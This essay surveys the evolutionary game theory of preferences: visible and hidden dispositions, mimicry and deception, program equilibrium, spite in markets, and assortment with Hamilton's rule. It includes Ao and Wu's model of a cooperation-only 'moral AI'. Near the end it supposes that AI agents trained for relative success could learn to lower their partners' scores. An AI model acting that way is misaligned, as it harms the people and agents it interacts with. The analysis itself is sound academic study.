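The efficient effort is 10/3, so the population moves in the opposite direction from what Dekel and colleagues' theorem would lead one to expect. This happens because Heifetz and colleagues let only the size of the bias vary. No fisher in their model can inherit preferences that lead to one effort next to the old type and a lower effort next to their own kind. Dekel and colleagues allow every possible preference over outcomes, so a fisher with such preferences will eventually appear.

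Herold and Kuzmics allow a still wider range of preferences, including ones that depend on the other person's type, and efficiency is then no longer necessary. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If, for example, each gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0, then defecting brings more whatever the other player does.

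Suppose everyone in the population tosses a coin to decide, which gives an average payoff of 2.25. Newcomers would get 2.25 by tossing a coin with the old type and 3 by cooperating with each other, so the secret handshake works. But if members of the old type toss coins only with each other and defect against everybody else, a newcomer gets at most 1 in nearly every meeting and soon dies out. The old type loses hardly anything, because newcomers are rare. Its members need only recognize that a newcomer isn't one of them, without knowing exactly what the newcomer wants.

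Herold and Kuzmics show that hostility of this kind can stabilise any symmetric outcome in which people get more than their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent can hold them to. The minmax payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma above is 1. The result also holds when people can almost always see each other's type.

The theorems about hidden preferences give firmer predictions than the theorems about visible ones. When preferences are hidden, play has to be a Nash equilibrium whichever preferences nature can produce. When they are visible, play may be efficient, slightly worse than play among materialists, or nearly anything else, depending on which preferences can arise and how far they can depend on the other person's type. Those two things depend on the creatures, and the mathematics can't determine them.

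### Mimics

Others can also imitate visible preferences. The economist Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that models with visible preferences leave out mimics, who look as if they want to cooperate but defect on those who trust them. Mimics get the benefit of the unusual preference without its disadvantages.

The offer example is vulnerable to bluffing. Suppose some responders look angry but will accept 2. While proposers offer 5 to everyone who looks angry, these bluffers get as much as the truly angry. If even one proposer in ten offers 2 to everybody, bluffers get 4.7 on average and the truly angry get 4.5, so the bluffers spread. Once fewer than 3/8 of angry-looking responders are truly angry, proposers do better by offering 2 to all responders, and anger no longer has any advantage.

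A common reply is that people's lips or eyes give away their feelings. In a later survey with Robson, Samuelson answered that such signals also evolve. Animals mimic each other, and some people make their living by misleading others about their intentions. Robson and Samuelson argue that a complete model has to include the evolution of preferences, of signals about preferences and of reactions to these signals.

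Frank's blush suggests why mimicry might reduce fitness. According to Heifetz and colleagues, Frank argued that people who could control their automatic bodily reactions would lie without being caught, but would also react more slowly to predators and enemies. Heifetz and colleagues therefore add signals to their model, and people lose fitness in proportion to the square of the gap between the disposition they signal and their real one. On the lake, if the loss equals the squared gap, fishers end up with a real bias of about 0.42 and display one of about 0.53. If the loss is a tenth of the squared gap, they display about the same bias, but the real one is only about 0.15. Everyone exaggerates, and the less fitness people lose by exaggerating, the closer they come to being materialists.

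In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Everyone inherits preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. The deceiver then knows what the other wants and can make them believe anything about what the deceiver will do. In all other meetings, both see each other's preferences.

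Heller and Mohlin find that even when deception is easy and has a low cost, only efficient outcomes can be stable, except in certain games, because two newcomers of equal sophistication can still recognise each other and use the secret handshake. But an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than what they call the effective cost of deception. This is the smallest ratio, across levels of sophistication, of the cost of the extra sophistication to its chance of deceiving the least sophisticated people.

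In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose the extra sophistication needed to deceive a partner costs 0.5. If deception works in one meeting out of five, its effective cost is 2.5 per success, which is more than the gain, so cooperation is stable. If it works in every second meeting, the effective cost is only 1, and deceivers can invade a population of cooperators. Mutual defection can't be stable either, because it is inefficient, so the population has no stable state.

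Heller and Mohlin thus make Samuelson's objection precise. Mimics ruin a commitment when they lose little by faking it compared with what they gain. But the model assumes that people of equal sophistication can always see each other's dispositions, and without this assumption it can't rule out inefficient outcomes. The assumption is more plausible for close acquaintances than for strangers who are equally good at lying.

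### Ignoring other people's preferences

A disposition can influence others only if they respond to it. In the models above, everyone always chooses the best response to the other person's preferences. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton drop this assumption and let selection also produce people who do the same thing no matter whom they meet.

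They study games in which one person's effort helps or harms the other, and the lake is again an example. Earlier work had found that if everyone deliberates and preferences are visible, selection on the lake favours people who subtract a fifth of the neighbour's payoff from their own when deciding what to do. A single fisher of this kind next to a materialist would fish at 4.21 and get 16.07, while the materialist would hold back to 3.95 and get 15.58. But if the neighbour fishes at 4 no matter what, the same fisher would choose 4.2 and get 15.96, less than the 16 a materialist would get.

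In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, no disposition is evolutionarily stable once fixed acts are possible. Several are neutrally stable, meaning that no rare alternative does better, but some do equally well and can become common by chance. One neutrally stable disposition is to always fish at an effort of 4. Another is to deliberate, subtracting a fifth of the neighbour's payoff from one's own. Fishers who do this choose an effort of 4.17 when they meet each other, and people who always fish at 4.17 would do equally well among them.

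Deliberation takes effort that an inherited routine doesn't, though, and even a tiny amount makes always fishing at 4 the only evolutionarily stable disposition. Fixed types can enter a population of deliberators because they avoid that effort. When fixed types are common, a visible preference no longer influences anyone.

The result changes again if people play many different games, because they then need a separate routine for each. DiGiovanni and colleagues penalize people who use routines for every distinct act they have to remember. They penalize deliberators for remembering a single number, their concern for the other person, and add a small penalty for thinking. They simulated populations of ten players for 30 rounds. In each round, players usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population and occasionally switched to a random strategy.

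In one set of runs, people spent half their time in a game where effort hardly affected the other person. They spent the other half in a second game, where the effect varied between runs from strongly harmful to strongly helpful. Deliberators took over in every case except one, in which the two games were so similar that a single fixed act suited both. Deliberators became spiteful when effort in the second game strongly harmed others, altruistic when it strongly helped others, and concerned only with their own payoff in between.

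These simulations show that such preferences can evolve, but not that they are likely to. For these runs, the researchers set the cost per remembered item at 0.001, a hundred times the cost of thinking and roughly the lowest level at which deliberators almost always won. They admit that this ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that people bear the cost of learning and recognising situations again and again, and the cost of acquiring a way of deliberating only once. The cost per item is small compared with the payoffs, at about 0.4 per cent of what a materialist earns in the game where effort hardly affects others.

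Complexity also weakens the argument for efficiency. Someone who uses the secret handshake has to behave differently towards different people, which lowers their payoff compared with a fixed routine. While handshakers are rare, they take this loss in every meeting and hardly ever meet one another, so they can't enter a population that always fishes at 4, although everyone there would be better off at 10/3.

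DiGiovanni and colleagues still assume that everyone knows what others want, because people who meet repeatedly can learn it. They suggest that their results might apply to AI agents trained together by reinforcement learning, because rewards adjust behaviour much as fitness does and developers often penalise complexity in training.

### Showing a commitment through software

People can't show others their dispositions directly, but they can delegate a decision to somebody or something whose instructions others can inspect. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to delegation. In almost every game of the kind they study, a player gains by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the player's own, as long as the other side can see those preferences. The responder in the offer example doesn't need a pill if she can hire an agent whose published contract obliges him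 to refuse an offer of 2.

Ao and Wu, whose model is described below, trace the game theory of such contracts to a 1991 paper by Chaim Fershtman and colleagues. In that paper, the parties hire agents under contracts that everybody can see, which can produce cooperation they couldn't achieve by playing the game themselves.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz applied the idea to software. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even though they play only once. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, and showed that such equilibria can produce any achievable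 payoffs that give both players at least what they could secure for themselves.

These programs resemble Herold and Kuzmics's hostile types, who treat their own kind well and punish everyone else, and they also allow a great many outcomes. Herold and Kuzmics modelled their types on a later paper about commitment devices that depend on each other. But comparing texts is fragile, because two programs that differ only in a stray space would defect against each other. More recent work by Emery Cooper and colleagues lets programs simulate each other instead, so cooperation doesn't require identical texts.

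### An AI that cannot defect

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, the economists Ao and Wu (2026) ask what happens when people can choose a delegate that cannot defect. People meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Some are selfish and care only about their material payoff. The others are conditional cooperators, who get 3 units of extra satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they value mutual cooperation at 6, more than the 5 they would get by defecting on a cooperator. Nobody can see which kind the other person is.

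If a conditional cooperator expects the other person to cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 6*q* to her and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so cooperating is at least as good exactly when *q* is at least 1/2. Selfish people always defect, so if fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, none of them can expect enough cooperation, and everybody defects. Both kinds then earn 1, and selection doesn't change their shares.

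Now suppose everyone acts through one of two AI systems, which cost nothing to use. The unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect, as its user prefers. The other, which Ao and Wu call the moral AI, can only cooperate. They use "moral" only for this restriction and don't assume that the system has values. Each person sees the other's choice of AI before play begins.

A selfish person never chooses the moral AI, since defecting always brings more. A conditional cooperator has a reason to choose it, because another conditional cooperator who sees that choice will cooperate in return. The moral AI also prevents mimicry, because choosing it commits a person to cooperating.

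Suppose a share *x* of the population are conditional cooperators and none of them uses the moral AI yet. When the first one to adopt it meets another conditional cooperator, they both cooperate instead of both defecting, and she gains 5 by her own standards. When she meets a selfish person, she gets 0 instead of 1. On average she gains 5*x* − (1 − *x*), which is positive if *x* is greater than 1/6. The moral AI can therefore bring about cooperation that would not otherwise occur when conditional cooperators make up between 1/6 and 1/2 of the population.

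Not all of them adopt it. Conditional cooperators always cooperate with someone who uses the moral AI, so if all the others used it, she could keep the unconstrained AI, enjoy mutual cooperation with them and still protect herself against selfish people. In equilibrium, the share that adopts it leaves conditional cooperators indifferent between the two systems. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60 per cent of them use the moral AI. The payoffs are then as follows, where everybody would get 1 without AI:

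| Person and AI | Share of the population | Payoff by their own standards | Material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, unconstrained | 2/3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Conditional cooperator, unconstrained | 2/15 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Conditional cooperator, moral | 1/5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

By their own standards, the conditional cooperators' payoff has doubled. But their average material payoff is only 1.16, against 1.8 for selfish people, who can now defect against partners who are unable to defect. Selection depends on the material payoff, so conditional cooperators become rarer. The moral AI then becomes less attractive, because its users meet fewer people who will respond to it. The decline continues until conditional cooperators make up 1/6 of the population and nobody uses the moral AI. Without AI, conditional cooperators would have remained at a third of the population.

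Here deliberation and selection lead to different dispositions even though everyone deliberates correctly. Each user of the moral AI chooses well given what she wants, but her choice makes later people less likely to want the same thing.

The same happens in a population that starts with more than half conditional cooperators. This population has other equilibria, including some in which conditional cooperators cooperate without using the moral AI, but selfish people earn more in all of them, and the share of conditional cooperators falls to 1/6.

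Ao and Wu compare their result with an argument that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made in 2023. He suggested that unconstrained AI systems have a competitive advantage because they can behave responsibly when it is useful without giving up other profitable actions. The constrained system also loses in Ao and Wu's model, even though its constraint is what makes it attractive. AI systems reproduce in a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, but in Ao and Wu's model only human preferences evolve, and the use of AI changes with them.

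More visibility helps the angry responder in the offer example but harms conditional cooperators. Suppose people see the other side's choice of AI only with probability *p*. A user whose AI goes unseen must still cooperate but gets nothing in return, so adoption is worthwhile only if *x*, the share of conditional cooperators, exceeds 1/(6*p*). Ao and Wu prove this for *p* above 1/3. If *p* is 1/2, the cutoff is 1/3, so a population with one-third conditional cooperators never starts using the moral AI, and that share stays the same.

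AI agents' dispositions may well become easier to see. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents that requires each agent to provide a card describing its provider, version and capabilities. So far, these cards don't certify what an agent is unable to do.

An imperfect constraint has the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI fails with a small probability *e*, leaving its user free to defect without the other person noticing. The other person still cooperates because the constraint usually holds, so the user can occasionally exploit them. This makes the moral AI more attractive than a perfect one, and the cutoff becomes (1 − *e*)/(6 − 2*e*), as long as *e* is below 1/3. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, conditional cooperators decline to 15.5 per cent of the population instead of 16.7.

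Ao and Wu also consider a version where either side can refuse to play after seeing the other's AI. If either refuses, both get a payoff of *o*, between 0 and 3. This allows an equilibrium in which everyone, including the selfish, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anybody who doesn't. Selfish people accept the constraint because others would otherwise refuse them, leaving them with less than 3. Everybody earns 3, so selection no longer works against conditional cooperators. The moral AI combined with refusal works much like Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates with its own kind and doesn't let others take advantage of it.

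But Ao and Wu find other equilibria in which selfish people still earn more, and none in which they earn less. If refusal gives both sides 0.5, such equilibria exist whenever conditional cooperators make up more than 1/12 of the population, including at shares where nobody would use the moral AI without the right to refuse. If refusal gives both sides 2, the equilibria they identify require a share above 1/3. Their model doesn't determine which equilibrium people will settle on. A user of the moral AI is safe from exploitation only if she turns away unconstrained partners, and she has no reason to when she expects most of them to be conditional cooperators who will cooperate with her.

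## Spite and the pursuit of relative success

Hidden anger died out in the offer example, but that calculation assumed a large population. When someone competes with only a few others, accepting a small loss to cause them a larger one can be an advantage, even if nobody knows about the disposition or reacts to it.

Spite is the willingness to give up some of one's own material payoff to lower someone else's. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) treats it as the opposite of altruism, the willingness to bear a cost to benefit someone. Selection can favour spite for two unrelated reasons. First, a spiteful agent may lose payoff but lose less than the rivals it competes with to leave copies. Second, others may see that the agent is spiteful and give way, so that its own payoff rises.

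In a simple market, two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. The price is 12 minus their total output, so a seller that sells *x* while its rival sells *y* earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*). Its best response is to sell 6 − *y*/2. Two materialists, who each maximize their own profit, therefore sell 4 each at a price of 4, and each earns 16. If both sold only 3, each would earn 18, but either could then earn more by selling 4.5.

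### Losing less than the rival

Suppose one seller raises its output to 6 while the other stays at 4. The price falls from 4 to 2, so the larger seller earns 12 and its rival earns 8. The larger seller has lost 4, but its rival has lost 8. Both sell at the same price, so whoever sells more earns more, as long as the price is above zero.

Now suppose neither seller deliberates. Each usually copies the output of whoever earned more last time, and occasionally tries an output at random. After the move to 6, the rival copies it, the price drops to zero and nobody earns anything. If one of them then returns to 4 at random, the price rises to 2. That seller earns 8 instead of nothing, but the other earns 12, so the first copies it and both sell 6 again. A seller with output *x* earns (*x* − *y*)(12 − *x* − *y*) more than a rival with output *y*. Against a rival that sells 6, this difference is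 −(*x* − 6)², so a seller with any other output earns less than its rival.

Milton Friedman conjectured that profit maximisation sums up what a firm needs to survive. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that this is not generally true. A firm that gives up some profit to hurt its competitors even more lowers its own chance of survival but is still more likely to survive than they are. This requires market power, because a firm too small to affect the price would only hurt itself.

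*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) shows that identical sellers who share a market and imitate one another reach the Walrasian outcome in the long run, as summarised in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010). In that outcome, the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, which is zero in the market above.

Apesteguia and colleagues also found that the slightest difference in costs undermines the result. Suppose one seller pays 0.01 per unit and the other pays nothing. Both sell 6 until the seller without costs tries 5.9. At a price of 0.1 it earns 0.59, while its rival takes in 0.60, pays 0.06 in costs and keeps 0.54. The rival copies the lower output, and through many such small steps the pair can drift away from 6. In the long run, they spend some time at every output that both might choose.

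The Walrasian outcome still predicted the results well when the researchers tested this in experiments. But people may copy others mainly while they are inexperienced. Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that participants were drawn to imitation at first but later learned to move beyond it.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2001) extends Vega-Redondo's result to other games, including the shared use of a natural resource. If the two people on the lake copied whichever of them did better, they would end up at an effort of 5 and each earn 12.5, compared with 16 for two materialists.

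### How many rivals, and how close

Adding sellers doesn't remove the effect if they all sell in the same market. Eleven materialists would sell 1 each, at a price of 1. If one of them sells 1.5, the price falls to 0.5, so it earns 0.75 and the other ten earn 0.5 each. As with two sellers, copying drives the price to zero. But total output rises only from 11 to 12, compared with 8 to 12 for two sellers, because a market with eleven materialists is already quite competitive.

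The effect weakens if a seller competes for copies mainly with sellers it can't hurt. Suppose that many pairs of sellers trade in separate markets and all sell *x*, and that one seller changes its output to *y*. Let *s* be the chance that a given competitor for copies is its market rival and not a seller in another market, whose profit the change doesn't affect. The seller then does better than its average competitor if the change raises its own profit minus *s* times its rival's profit. So selection favours the change that a seller would choose if it gave its rival's profit a weight of −*s*. The output that maximises this weighted sum is 6 − (1 − *s*)*x*/2, and no change helps once everyone sells 12/(3 − *s*).

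If *N* sellers meet in random pairs, each seller competes for copies with *N* − 1 others, one of which is its market rival, so *s* is 1/(*N* − 1). Schaffer had used this kind of comparison in 1988 to define evolutionary stability for small populations. The standard definition doesn't work in such populations, because a single newcomer never meets its own kind but noticeably affects what the others earn.

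| Sellers in the population | Chance *s* that a competitor is the market rival | Stable output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 4.15 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 1/99 | 4.01 | 15.9 |

In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued from kinship that selection can favour harming someone at a cost to oneself if the victim is less closely related to the attacker than an average member of the population. The average includes the attacker, who is perfectly related to itself, so in a population of *N* a random other member has a relatedness of −1/(*N* − 1), which is the same weight as above. In a population of millions this is practically zero.

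But spite can matter in a very large population if competition is local. Suppose each town has two shops, and the more profitable one opens the town's next branch. Then *s* is 1 however many towns there are. If half of a shop's competitors for new branches are in other towns, *s* is 1/2, and the stable output is 4.8.

None of this depends on anyone seeing a disposition, so hidden anger can also survive in a small enough population. Alger and Weibull describe a model by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler in which each person plays an ultimatum game once as proposer and once as responder, and nobody can see who would refuse a low offer. Suppose that one of four people is angry and that, as in the offer example, the proposer can offer 5 or 2 out of 10. Proposers still offer 2, because they expect 8 × 2/3, or about 5.3, from it and only 5 from the higher offer. The angry person earns 8 in total,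 all of it as proposer. Each of the others earns about 7.3, made up of 2 as responder and an average of 5.3 as proposer, because they meet the angry person one time in three.

When the angry person refuses, she gives up 2 units and the proposer loses 8. Because the group is so small, this lowers the others' average by more than the 2 she gives up. In a group of six, she would still earn 8, but the others would average 8.4, so anger would decline.

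Ok and Vega-Redondo's finding that selection favours materialists when preferences are hidden depends on population size. Alger and Weibull report that, in a large class of games, materialists may be unstable in small populations but are stable above some population size.

### Spite that others can see

Suppose now that one seller is spiteful and maximises its own profit minus its rival's, and that the rival knows this. The difference is (*x* − *y*)(12 − *x* − *y*), and the spiteful seller's best output is 6, whatever the rival sells. The rival is a materialist, so it responds by selling 3. The price is 3, and the spiteful seller earns 18 while its rival earns 9.

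The seller still sells 6, but this now increases its profit because the rival cuts back from 4 to 3. The seller is still spiteful in the sense defined above. With its rival selling 3, it could earn 20.25 by selling 4.5, and selling 6 instead lowers its own profit by 2.25 and its rival's by 4.5. Its spite works as a commitment, with the same result as if it could move first and bind itself to an output. Ok and Vega-Redondo found that whenever moving first in this way would be profitable, a type that is visibly committed to the first mover's choice does better than materialists.

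Visible spite can spread in a population of any size. A spiteful seller earns 18, more than the 16 that materialists earn with one another. Few materialists in a large population ever meet a spiteful seller, so spite's advantage there doesn't depend on the rival earning only 9.

But as spiteful sellers become common, they begin to meet each other, and two of them sell 6 each and earn nothing. Selection therefore favours a smaller weight. To find it, suppose the rival maximises its own profit minus *b* times the other seller's profit. If the first seller sells *x*, the rival's best output is 6 − (1 − *b*)*x*/2, so it sells *k* = (1 − *b*)/2 fewer units for each extra unit the first seller sells.

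1. An extra unit brings in the price, *P*, and lowers the price of the *x* units that the seller already sells. Because the rival cuts back, the price falls by only 1 − *k*. The seller's profit is therefore highest where *P* = (1 − *k*)*x*.
2. A seller takes its rival's output as given when it chooses its own, so it reckons with the price falling by 1. If it puts a weight of −*a* on the rival's profit, it regards this as a loss on its own *x* units but as a partial gain on the rival's *y* units. It chooses the output at which *P* = *x* − *ay*.
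3. The two outputs are the same when *ay* = *kx*. If both sellers have the same weight, they sell the same amount, so *a* = *k* = (1 − *a*)/2, which gives *a* = 1/3.

When both sellers put a weight of 1/3 on reducing the other's profit, each sells 4.5 at a price of 3 and earns 13.5. This weight is stable because a seller with any other weight earns less against a seller with this one. A materialist would sell 3.6 and earn about 13, and a seller that cared as much about reducing its rival's profit as raising its own would sell 6 and earn 12.

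Each seller earns 13.5, less than the 16 that each materialist earned. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* compares groups in which everybody is equally altruistic or spiteful. More altruism can reduce the group's total payoff only if the equilibrium is unstable, so more spite can never raise the total at a stable equilibrium.

A population will not necessarily reach a stable weight. The best weight against a materialist is 1, and the best weight against a seller with a weight of 1 is 0, so a population that always jumped straight to the best weight would keep alternating between 0 and 1. Heifetz and colleagues proved that populations converge to the stable weight from any starting mix of types, but only for markets in which the rival's output affects a seller's price at most two-fifths as strongly as the seller's own output does. In the market here, both outputs affect the price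 equally, so their proof does not cover it.

### When selection favours altruism

Whether selection favours spite depends on how the other side responds. Bester and Güth (1994, published in a journal in 1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, study pairs in which each person's material payoff is (*a* − *x*)*x* + *cxy*, where *a* is any positive number, *x* is the person's own effort and *y* is the other's. The seller market is the case *a* = 12 and *c* = −1. If *c* is positive, each person's effort helps the other and makes the other's effort more worthwhile.

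They found that some altruism is stable when *c* is positive and that pure self-interest is stable when *c* is negative, but they had not allowed negative weights on the other person's payoff. Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and the economist Alex Possajennikov, in the same year, did allow them, and spite is then stable when *c* is negative. Whether *c* is positive or negative, the stable weight is then *c*/(2 − *c*), which is −1/3 for the sellers and +1/3 when *c* is 1/2. As in the derivation above, this weight equals the amount by which the other person changes their effort when one does a unit more.

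When *c* = 1/2, an altruist can gain. Two materialists each put in an effort of 8 and get 64. If one of them visibly gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/3, she raises her effort to about 8.7, and he responds by raising his to about 8.2. She then gets about 64.3 and he gets 66.9. His larger gain hardly matters in a large population, where she competes with thousands of materialists who still get 64. If the two of them were the whole population, her type would disappear. Once everybody has a weight of 1/3, each puts in 9 and gets 67.5.

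Alger and Weibull proved a more general version of the rule for large populations in which individuals can see each other's preferences. Efforts are strategic complements if more effort by one side makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. Altruism evolves when efforts are complements and spite when they are substitutes. Materialists are stable when neither side's effort affects how much the other wants to do.

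The rule doesn't depend on whether effort helps or harms the other side. Suppose two neighbours both benefit from a clear drain, and the more one clears, the less the other thinks is worth doing. Their efforts are substitutes, even though each one's work helps the other. If one neighbour visibly cares little for the other, or wishes them ill, that neighbour will do less and the other will do more to make up for it.

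Alger and Weibull suggest that the rule might explain differences between human populations. Hunting big game requires teamwork, so hunters' efforts are complements. Gatherers' efforts are independent, or substitutes if food is scarce and people must walk further when others have picked the nearby plants. Selection could then sustain more altruism among the hunters, though this is a conjecture from the model and not a finding about real populations.

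In some games, selection favours a mixture of types. Alger and Weibull describe one such game, from work by Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull, in which two people compete for a resource and each can fight or yield. If both yield, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that person gets 4 and the other nothing, and if both fight, each gets −1. Two materialists each fight with probability 2/3 and get 2/3 on average. If materialists can see that someone always fights, they yield, and the fighter gets 4. Such fighters spread until they make up 10/13 of the population, when both types average only 2/13.

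In *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, Konrad (2002) found that if a population consists only of altruists and envious people, a particular mix of the two is evolutionarily stable in contests. This mixed population does better than a population of narrowly rational individuals.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build on Bolle's and Possajennikov's results and suggest that such models, in which agents can see each other's preferences, might apply to AI agents trained together. If a developer instead selected for relative success by repeatedly pairing agents and keeping whichever scored higher, an agent could gain by lowering its partner's score, whether or not the partner could see its preferences.

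### Which kind of spite a deliberating agent would choose

A materialist seller would choose visible spite if it could. If its rival is a materialist and will see its preferences before choosing an output, adopting a weight of 1 raises its profit from 16 to 18. If both sellers choose their weights at the same time, they can settle at 1/3, the same weight that selection favors, because the weight that no rare type can beat is also a best response to itself. Each then earns 13.5, so both would prefer that neither could choose a weight, in which case each would earn 16.

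Firms can make a similar choice when they hire managers. In a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, which Alger and Weibull describe, two owners choose how much their managers' pay depends on profit and how much on sales. Each manager knows the other's pay scheme. A manager with a sales bonus produces more, which leads the other firm to produce less, so both owners reward sales. The managers who decide on output therefore don't try to maximise profit, even though the owners want only profit.

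Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, find that evolution and deliberate choice can lead to different results. In one version of their market, sellers evolve a taste for selling itself. When production costs are close to zero and the paper's numbers are scaled to the market used here, this taste is stable if each unit sold feels like an extra 2.4 of profit. Each seller then sells 4.8 units and earns about 11.5. In another version, owners hire agents, pay them for each unit sold and leave them to bear the production costs. Each owner then chooses a contract under which the agent sells 4 units, the same number the materialists sold.

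This is because the agents don't react to each other. An agent who earns a fixed amount per unit sells the same quantity whatever the other firm does, so neither owner can make the other's agent cut back. If only one owner can hire an agent and the other seller maximises profit, the owner with the agent gains, and its agent sells 6. Fershtman and Judd's managers care about profit as well as sales, so they respond to the other firm, and their owners end up with the more competitive result. Whether a deliberating seller can get what selection would give it therefore depends on the contracts or preferences available.

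A seller that wants only profit has no reason to move from 4 to 6 while its rival stays at 4, because it would lose 4 in profit. It would make the move only if it wanted to rank above its rival, either for its own sake or because something else it wants depends on rank. For example, a bank might lend only to the more profitable of the two firms. Selection in a small or local population favours the move even if the seller has no such wish, because a type spreads there by earning more than its neighbours, even if its own profit falls.

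A deliberating seller therefore does badly in a market where everyone else copies the most profitable seller. If both sellers produce 6 and one starts to maximise its profit, it will cut its output to 3. The price rises to 3, and the seller earns 9 where it earned nothing before. But its rival, still producing 6, now earns 18. If others copy the more profitable type, the deliberating seller disappears, although both sellers earned more while it was there.

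## Cooperation when like meets like

Spite can spread in a small group because a rare spiteful individual never meets its own type, while its rivals do meet it. When individuals meet their own type more often than others do, selection favours the opposite disposition, and creatures can evolve to help others to their own disadvantage, even if nobody can see anyone's preferences. Biologists use the term assortment for like types meeting more often than they would by chance.

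### The Prisoner's Dilemma with assortment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose every individual inherits one of the two acts, and a share *x* of the population cooperates. If pairs form at random, everyone has the same chance of meeting a cooperator, so defectors earn more on average, whatever the value of *x*.

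Suppose a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*x*, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − *s*)*x*. The difference between these probabilities, *s*, measures assortment. It is 0 if pairs form at random and 1 if each type meets only itself.

A cooperator gets 3 if the partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, so cooperators average 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*)*x*. A defector gets 1 for certain and another 4 if the partner cooperates, so defectors average 1 + 4(1 − *s*)*x*. Cooperators therefore earn more when 3*s* − 1 > (1 − *s*)*x*.

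- While cooperators are rare, *x* is close to 0, so they spread if *s* is greater than 1/3.
- Once nearly everyone cooperates, *x* is close to 1, and rare defectors earn less than cooperators if *s* is greater than 1/2.
- Between these values the two types coexist, and cooperators make up (3*s* − 1)/(1 − *s*) of the population.

At *s* = 0.4, a third of the population cooperates. The probability of meeting a cooperator is 0.6 for cooperators and 0.2 for defectors, and both types earn 1.8 on average. Defectors would earn more than cooperators if cooperators became more common than this, and less if they became rarer.

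Assortment can arise between siblings. Suppose couples form without regard to type, and each child copies the type of one parent, picked at random. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and are alike. Otherwise they copy different parents, and their types are independent. A cooperator's sibling then cooperates with probability 1/2 + *x*/2 and a defector's sibling with probability *x*/2, so *s* is 1/2. With these payoffs, cooperation between siblings spreads through the whole population.

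The economist Theodore Bergstrom worked out the general calculation in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*. The paper also covers cases where people choose partners using clues that only partly reveal their types.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, W. D. Hamilton proposed that a gene for helping relatives spreads if *rb* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely the two are related. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derives the rule from the two meeting probabilities. Suppose that cooperating always costs the cooperator *c* and always gives the partner *b*. Cooperators then lose *c* in every meeting, but their probability of receiving *b* is higher than defectors' by *s*. They do better than defectors if *sb* is greater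 than *c*, so *s*, the degree of assortment, takes the place of *r*.

Hamilton recognised that kinship is only one source of assortment. In a 1975 paper that Skyrms quotes, Hamilton wrote that it makes no difference whether altruists settle together because they are related, because they recognise each other as altruists, or because the gene for altruism also affects where they like to live.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating costs 1 against a defector (0 instead of 1) and 2 against a cooperator (3 instead of 5). Hamilton's rule still works, but both the benefit, 3 + *x*, and the cost, 1 + *x*, rise as cooperation spreads. Cooperators earn more when *s*(3 + *x*) is greater than 1 + *x*. Setting *x* to 0 gives the threshold of 1/3, and setting it to 1 gives the threshold of 1/2.

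Biologists disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is, partly because they use the name for different statements. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish a version that is always true, an approximate one that assumes weak selection, and a special one that needs other restrictive assumptions. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, note that Hamilton originally assumed that costs and benefits add up. More recent work extends the rule to other cases by redefining costs and benefits. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues, in *Inclusive Fitness*, also conclude that the rule's generality depends on how one defines them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that the rule gives the right answer at every *x*, but only if the costs and benefits change with *x*.

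### What selection makes people want

The cooperators so far have inherited an act. If people inherit preferences and deliberate about how to satisfy them, assortment affects which preferences spread. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, worked out how this happens when nobody can see anyone else's preferences. As before, let *w*(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff of playing *x* against *y*. They found that selection favours people who maximise

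(1 − κ) *w*(*x*, *y*) + κ *w*(*x*, *x*),

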